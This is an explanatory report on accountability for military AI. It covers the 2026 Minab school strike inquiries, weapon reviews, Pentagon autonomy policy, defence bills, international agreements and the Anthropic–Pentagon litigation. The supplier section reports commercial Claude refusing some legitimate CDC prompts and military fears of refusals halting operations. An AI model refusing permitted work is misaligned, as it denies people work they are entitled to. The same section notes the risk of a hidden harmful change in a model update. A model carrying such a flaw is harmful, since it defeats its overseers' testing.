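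The US certainly used AI elsewhere in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program, identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. The Decoder refers to earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that about 5,000 targets were attacked in 96 hours, an average of one every 69 seconds, and that xAI's Grok model generated 2,000 of them. None of these reports establishes that an AI system proposed the school as a target. To find out, an investigator would need the logs showing how the school's entry moved from the DIA's database into the strike plan.

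### What the inquiries have produced

The US opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault, according to Michigan Public. CENTCOM received the findings in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said it needed to look further because the failures went back years. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed the standard review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the investigation's report had been almost finished for months, but that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect its publication before the midterm elections on 3 November.

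Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe of the Iran school strike in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand did so again in October (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, 2026). Such letters put pressure on the Pentagon but do not compel it to answer, whereas a congressional committee could issue a subpoena.

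The most detailed public judgement comes from a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council. In September it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the US "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission found that the US had deliberately aimed at the building but had not properly checked what it was, and called this failure "beyond mere negligence". It did not find that anyone knew children were inside.

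The mission's finding is serious, but it rests on "reasonable grounds," a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot prosecute anyone. The US government did not reply to the mission's three letters, according to Shalev, so the mission had no American account to weigh. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

### Could anyone be convicted?

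Most legal analyses of the strike agree that the US broke the rule on precautions. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) considers a breach almost certain even if the attackers made their mistake in good faith. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) quotes the organisation's Washington director as saying that the findings could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". A breach of this rule makes the state responsible, but it isn't in itself a war crime.

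Opinions differ on whether anyone also committed a war crime. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, writes that attacking civilians is a war crime only if done intentionally and with the required knowledge. According to Just Security, an error from old data falls well short of this. Lawfare argues that people who acted recklessly enough may be guilty. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further and finds the failures so obvious that it would be hard to deny the planners at least consciously accepted the risk.

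Criminal liability depends more on which report about the warnings is correct than on whether AI proposed the target. If the analyst's 2019 note never reached the planners, the military as an organisation had the information, but perhaps nobody who approved the strike did. A conviction requires the same person to have had the knowledge and made the decision. If planners saw warnings about old data and dismissed them to save time, as CNN's sources allege, a prosecutor has a much better case for recklessness and an easy one for dereliction of duty. Woodcock and Dorsey expect complex systems to obscure what information was available to whom, so AI could make it harder to establish what the planners knew.

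Minab is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap. Nothing reported so far suggests that a machine behaved in a way nobody could foresee. Old records are a familiar danger. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. The US later paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the people killed and injured, and the CIA dismissed one officer.

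### Who has answered for it?

When the Associated Press covered the UN report in September, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor published its own findings (*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, carried by The New Indian Express, 2026). President Trump first said that Iran was responsible. By June, Crust News reports, he was saying that "Mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose. None of these accounts mentions a criminal charge, discipline of a named officer, or compensation for the families.

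The families have few ways to change this. The exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act would probably defeat a claim against the US. A claim against a supplier would need evidence that its software contributed to the strike and didn't match what the military had ordered. Iran could ask for compensation on the families' behalf, as it did after the Vincennes attack, but it would need a new legal basis for taking the US to court. Neither country belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the ICC's authority over crimes on its territory, but that would also expose Iranian officials to investigation, and the UN mission has accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity. Dereliction of duty remains the most plausible charge, and only the US military can bring it.

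## What checks must military AI pass before it is used?

An armed force runs most of the checks on its AI before use, and it also controls most of the records and penalties after an unlawful attack. Civilian AI laws largely exclude military use. Armed forces rely instead on legal reviews of new weapons, internal approval procedures and purchasing rules, so a defence ministry usually approves its own systems.

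### Where civilian AI law stops

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. EU lawmakers reasoned that national security is each member state's responsibility and that international law is better suited to regulating warfare.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lends an image-recognition program to the border police, the Act applies to the police's use of it. A company that offers a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties as a provider when an army becomes a customer. The European Commission could therefore ask the company how it tested the model, but could not ask the army how it used the model to choose targets.

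Other rules have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI leaves out national defence, and the White House's rules on how federal agencies use AI exclude national security systems. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that calls for a separate policy on those systems. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders personally answerable for keeping AI from censoring speech, embedding ideological bias or enabling unauthorised surveillance, duties that have little to do with mistakes in targeting.

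### Weapon reviews under Article 36

In a weapon review, a state checks whether a new weapon or method of warfare is lawful before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also contains the rules on distinction and precautions, requires member states to carry out these reviews. They must determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops or buys a weapon, so an importer cannot rely on the seller's review alone.

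More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a small minority have publicly described a regular review procedure. The US has not joined, but the Pentagon has required similar reviews since 1974, and lawyers in each military service conduct them.

Reviewers are usually military lawyers with advice from engineers and doctors. They ask roughly these questions:

- Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers?
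- Does the weapon by its nature cause suffering that serves no military purpose?
- Can its users aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects?
- Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

AI mainly complicates the third question. A program that reliably recognises tanks in open desert might mistake lorries for tanks in a city. Reviewers could approve it for desert use only, but they would need test results from both places to set that limit. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal and expected use, and do not have to foresee every possible misuse.

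Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure for reviewing weapons. It gives no outside body the right to see a review, and states do not have to publish the results. There is therefore a standard for weapon reviews, but usually only the state that wants the weapon judges whether the weapon meets it.

### Software that changes, and software that only advises

A review is easiest when the weapon stays the same afterwards. Suppose a state requires a program to misidentify fewer than one target in 1,000. Even if the program makes no mistakes in testing, testers need about 3,000 trials to be 95% confident that it meets this requirement. A program that makes exactly one mistake in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without an error:

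0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

If the supplier retrains a model after its trials, the results are, strictly speaking, evidence only about the old version. An armed force that installs an update every month has to repeat the trials each time, choose a smaller set of tests that would catch most new faults, or accept less certainty.

A change that significantly alters what a weapon does should lead to a new review, but it is often unclear which software updates change a weapon that much. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), points out that AI is typically part of something else. Armed forces may acquire it inside a new vehicle, as an upgrade to old equipment, or as software that many systems share. With an upgrade or shared software, there may be no obvious point at which lawyers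 have a "new weapon" to review.

States have not agreed on whether decision-support systems, such as programs that rank targets, need review under Article 36. A state can argue that such a program is not a weapon because it doesn't fire anything. But a state could also treat it as a new method of warfare and review it, because it changes how an armed force chooses what to attack. The second reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better.

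Reviewing the weapon alone can miss the source of an error. At Minab, the missile apparently hit the building that planners had chosen, and the reported fault was an old label in a database, which a review of the missile would not have found.

### Directive 3000.09 step by step

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets the US approval procedure for autonomous weapons. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered Defense Secretary Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The Pentagon must also brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on Congress's annual defence bills. This section describes the procedure in the 2023 version.

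Under the directive's main standard, a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each shot. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person can assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official described the policy more strictly, saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop", which many people would take to mean that someone approves every attack.

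A proposed weapon goes through these steps:

1. Officials decide whether the weapon is autonomous or only semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, and it does not need the senior review.
2. They check whether the weapon falls under an exemption.
3. Before formal development begins, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider whether the design allows for human judgement, how it limits the effects of a failure, and how the developers plan to test it.
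4. Testers try the weapon under realistic conditions, and lawyers review whether it is lawful.
5. Before troops use it, senior officials must approve it again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering.

A later version needs another senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those the officials approved. This rule covers updates, but the Pentagon decides which differences are substantial.

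The main exemption covers autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects such as missiles, not people. The exemption has a practical basis because these weapons may have only seconds to respond, but they can still kill by mistake. In 2003, largely automatic Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq misidentified a British and an American aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three people. The directive also does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed systems.

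The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", although the legal review is still mandatory.

How officials classify a weapon in the first step can determine whether it is reviewed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. For example, if an operator selects a convoy and a drone decides which vehicle to hit, officials could call the drone semi-autonomous and skip the review.

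The review may not have happened often. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no lethal programme had been autonomous enough to trigger it or every such programme had received a waiver, though it noted that recent Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. Breaking Defense also quoted Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the directive's 2023 revision, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

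Lawfare welcomed the Pentagon's revised directive for clarifying which systems need extra scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having procedures, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Both judgements are reasonable. The directive helps with accountability by naming the officials who must approve a weapon, but those officials work for the department that wants it.

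### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that prioritised speed. He told officials to make the US an "AI-first" force. Basumallik and colleagues quote his judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hiebert writes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that, under the strategy, AI agents would be used in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

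The strategy also calls for the Pentagon to be using new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for thousands of trials. It sets up a board that can waive internal requirements not set by statute, and it introduces the any-lawful-use clauses that the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over in February.

Congress had set a much slower timetable in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major systems by January 2028. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a system is "major" if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A powerful targeting tool with 50 expert users could therefore be exempt from the mandatory assessment.

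### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Several senators wanted firmer rules, and Just Security counted five who introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June.

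Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's version keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also adds requirements that a tester could check. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system must give them enough data to monitor it, and it must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

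The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, set testing criteria, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not include the ban Senator Gillibrand had proposed on AI choosing nuclear targets. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* also lists reviews of AI models and assessments of their effects on privacy.

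The target-selection records would probably matter most for accountability, because the Pentagon could no longer decide whether to keep the evidence needed in a case like Minab. The weakest point is that the committee's text does not address the existing waiver process, as Basumallik and colleagues note, so it is unclear whether a deputy secretary could still use it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee supports wider adoption of AI. Its draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its summary highlights permission to set up a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

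The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its policy, which must include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. That would make it easier to find the responsible person. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, mentions autonomous systems only as a technology to accelerate.

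The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) deals with autonomy in separate, narrow sections of its procurement and research titles. One sets standards for autonomous defences against small drones, and another covers autonomy in unmanned ships. A third concerns the Pentagon's operational testing office and access to its annual reports.

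These titles don't show whether the Senate committee's framework survived, because the House had placed its own AI policy much later, in the title on cyberspace. Under the Senate committee's approach, Congress would set minimum requirements that a future defence secretary could not remove, while the House's approach would have the Pentagon write most of the rules itself, within limits set by Congress. When the committee released the negotiated text, both chambers still had to pass it.

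### Who inspects compliance, and what is published?

Several bodies inside the US government can check the Pentagon's work, but the public sees little of what they find. Since fiscal 2024, Congress has added a new reporting duty almost every year:

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, and the reason, within 30 days |
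| Fiscal 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, deployed or given a waiver, every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 | Each waiver, within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration |

The waiver notices must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. An unclassified notice isn't necessarily published, so a journalist may still depend on a committee to release it. Basumallik and colleagues also found that the Pentagon need not tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period. A temporary exception could therefore last for years without attracting attention.

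The Senate committee wanted the operational testing office to check whether autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The office would then struggle to do such demanding tests.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides a more independent check. It can recommend improvements but cannot stop the Pentagon from using a weapon. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times, summarises a GAO audit of the Pentagon's AI oversight. The audit found that the office in charge was 70% understaffed, nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and the main coordinating council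 had gone months without meeting.

### Britain's broader rules

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. Military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence research centre conduct the weapon reviews. The ministry published a description of the process in 2016 but does not publish the reviews.

In November 2024 the ministry also issued JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI. It applies to AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, including software that only advises, such as a program that ranks targets for an analyst. Directive 3000.09 would not cover such a program. JSP 936 also requires the main parts of the organisation to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

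The British government has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, although a House of Lords committee recommended one in 2023. The defence ministry's policy, JSP 936, covers all military AI, so officials can't avoid it by calling a weapon semi-autonomous. The American directive is narrower but more exact about who must approve a weapon and when. In both countries the defence ministry wrote the policy and mostly checks its own compliance.

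### What have states agreed internationally?

Article 36 binds the states that joined the protocol. Most later agreements on military AI bind nobody.

| Agreement or text | Date | Who supports it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | 1977 | More than 170 member states, not including the US or Israel | Yes, for members |
| Declaration of the first summit on responsible military AI, The Hague | 2023 | Signatories included China | No |
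| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | 2024 | More than 60 states, including the US but not China | No |
| Pathways to Action, Spain | February 2026 | 35 of 85 participating states | No |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | 2023 to 2025 | Large majorities | No |
| Draft text on autonomous weapons under the conventional weapons convention | Negotiations in 2026 | Still under negotiation in March 2026 | Only if it becomes a treaty, and only for states that join |
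| Statements by Trump and Xi | November 2026 | The US and China | No |

The February 2026 declaration was meant to put the general principles of the first two summits into practice. It drew on a report by a global commission of experts, who recommended keeping humans responsible from a system's design to its use and never letting AI authorise a nuclear strike. The US, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign. Hiebert wants the smaller military powers that did sign to develop a code of conduct anyway, so that it is ready if the largest powers become interested. Such a code could shape how those countries buy and use AI, but would have little influence on the armed forces that use it most.

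A binding treaty could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and negotiations resumed in Geneva in March 2026. The negotiators' mandate ran until September, and a review conference in November was due to decide what to do with their draft. The members work by consensus, so any one of them can block a new treaty. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control but Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

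The General Assembly decides by vote, so no state can block it. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. A year later it passed another, by 166 to 3, which set up consultations in New York open to all UN members. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed another resolution by 156 to 5, with the US and Russia among the five. These votes show wide support for rules, but they don't require any state to change a weapon.

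Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Without a text, neither country can easily show that the other has broken the promise, and "involved" could mean anything from approving every target to switching a system on.

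### Procurement as a point of control

States that sign no new agreement still have to buy their AI or pay someone to develop it. Goussac and Boulanin argue that procurement, the process of acquiring equipment for an armed force, is a good stage to apply legal duties and general principles. A buyer can turn a vague principle into a condition that the supplier must meet before it gets paid.

Procurement typically has six phases, from working out what the armed force needs to reviewing what it bought. Goussac and Boulanin emphasize two of them. When officials specify the technical requirements, they can set acceptable error rates, confidence levels, documentation and testing methods. When they negotiate the contract, they can decide what the supplier must prove and who is accountable for which failures. A contract for a targeting program, for example, could require a log of every recommendation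 and retesting after each update. Designing a system around such requirements is usually cheaper than adding them afterwards.

They recommend that states write their commitments on military AI into their procurement rules, publish what they expect from suppliers, and discuss procurement in international talks. With published expectations, a court or parliament could compare what an armed force asked for with what it accepted, even if the test results stayed secret.

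The main obstacle is speed, because traditional procurement is far too slow for software. It suits large equipment such as the F-35 fighter, which the US conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Goussac and Boulanin don't think faster buying has to weaken checks. If an armed force buys software in short cycles, it can test each version and name the person who accepts it. But this works only if the buyer has its own experts to test suppliers' claims, and many armed forces have too few. Goussac and Boulanin also found it difficult to establish how states apply their principles when they buy AI, so there is still little evidence that these checks work in practice.

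Procurement can also reveal what an armed force is planning. Hiebert describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of purchasing requests that China's armed forces had issued since 2022. The requests covered AI to pilot unmanned combat vehicles, track ships and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Outsiders could learn this from the requests even though China had signed neither the Seoul document nor the 2026 declaration.

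## Can a supplier limit what an armed force does with its model?

An armed force can set conditions when it buys AI, and some suppliers have tried to set their own. In 2026 this led to a legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for two purposes, and the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. Two federal courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. The dispute was over contract wording, because a supplier has few other ways to control a model on a military network.

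### What a supplier can control

A supplier has four main ways to limit how an armed force uses its model. It can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, host the model on its own computers, or stop supplying it.

| Lever | If the supplier hosts the model | If the model runs on a classified or disconnected network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier can compare the use with the terms, as far as it is allowed to look | The terms still bind, but the supplier relies on others to learn of a breach |
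| Built-in refusals | They work, and the supplier can correct mistakes | They still work, but correcting them takes a new model |
| Hosting | The supplier can monitor and block requests | Lost, unless the supplier's own cleared staff run the system |
| Withdrawal | The supplier can cut off access at once | The supplier can refuse new versions, but the installed copy keeps running |

The best public evidence about a classified deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuit, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. A monitoring program scores them for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot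 block anything. Once a model is installed, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down. The company's usage policy is therefore a "purely contractual limit".

Built-in refusals still work on such a network because they are part of the model's weights. However, the model has only the information its user provides, and a request to find the vehicles in a photograph looks much the same whether the user is planning a rescue or an attack. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths, which is one reason armed forces distrust built-in refusals.

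### The two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and relations were good at first. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its policy for the Pentagon already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

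In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked for an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a model for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy made the clause mandatory in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

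Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and such records reveal much more when software combines them with millions of others.

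Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, as quoted by the radio station WFMD. The Pentagon objected to a company having any say in the matter. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to depart from one of the restrictions. If so, the Pentagon had a practical reason to object, because a commander may not have time to call a supplier.

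The restrictions were narrower than they seemed from the public argument. They did not prohibit the military from using Claude to propose targets for a person to approve, as the military reportedly did in the war against Iran. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both restrictions, they would probably have made no difference to a strike like the one on the Minab school.

### From ultimatum to blacklisting

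Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

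Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred the military's contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

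Michael then wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer later ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had based his measures against the company on two laws. It estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Other suppliers could see that they might lose revenue if they refused the Pentagon.

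### Judge Lin's ruling

In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims on 27 August. Her case concerned the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and the designation under a procurement law that Congress passed after warnings in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. She gave four main grounds.

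- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's own memorandum said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- **Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to respond before it lost the right to compete for federal work. It could easily have corrected the memorandum's central error, that it could disable Claude in the middle of an operation.
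- **The law's definition.** The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.
- **Procedure.** The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Hegseth did not explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered.

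By the time Lin ruled, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch off an installed model and was warning instead that the company could hide a harmful change in a new version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. This is a good answer to the claim of an emergency, but it is less reassuring about the risk itself, because testers can miss a deliberately hidden flaw. Lin also pointed out that many other suppliers could introduce hidden changes, so the risk did not justify singling out Anthropic.

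Her ruling does not give suppliers a right to impose terms. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else. In her view, it broke the law by going far beyond that to punish the company.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. It concerned Hegseth's use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

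The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk in the continued use of Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) gives the main military reason as the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This risk comes from how a model behaves, so it does not depend on Anthropic having remote access. The concern is reasonable for refusals built into a model, but the two restrictions in dispute were contract terms, which cannot make a model stop.

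At the hearing in May, Judges Katsas and Rao had already suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's loss of trust in the supplier were enough to justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In April the court had refused to suspend the exclusion, because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war.

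The rulings differ partly because they apply different statutes. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. It also lets an agency act before giving notice if an urgent national security interest requires it. Both provisions give the Pentagon more room than the law in Lin's case.

The statutes only partly explain why the courts differed, because both courts also considered the Constitution. Lin found direct evidence of retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority rejected the retaliation claim. The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had been entitled to respond before the Pentagon acted. A higher court could resolve these constitutional disagreements without choosing between the two statutes.

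Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for taking key meanings from a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. Arguing about the definition helps Anthropic because, if the Act does not cover an open disagreement over contract terms, a court can rule for the company without second-guessing the Pentagon's military judgement.

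### Where the dispute stands

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, warns of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians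 have supported the request.

The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The Pentagon could have avoided most of this. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon did not use the ordinary procurement channels for winding down a relationship with a supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

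### What other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon had other suppliers. xAI quickly agreed to provide its Grok model without restrictions, according to Lawfare. OpenAI announced a deal for classified use the day after Hegseth's announcement. The company listed three red lines of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than this list. It bars the model from directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". As Lawfare points out, the relevant policy is a Pentagon directive that Hegseth can rewrite. He could therefore loosen the contract's limit without any negotiation. The surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, which could allow monitoring with some constraints. Within days, OpenAI amended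 its terms to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI relied more on hosting. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with cleared employees involved, and that it would not install them on devices such as drones. This could give OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. But the contract allows all lawful purposes, so OpenAI may have little right to block a lawful request it dislikes. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though OpenAI had just won a deal while his own company was losing its place.

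Google ended its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees protested in 2018. Other companies took over, and Maven grew into the system that helped select targets in Iran. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations.

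| Supplier | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who can change the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the 2026 dispute | Banned by the usage policy | Both parties, by agreement |
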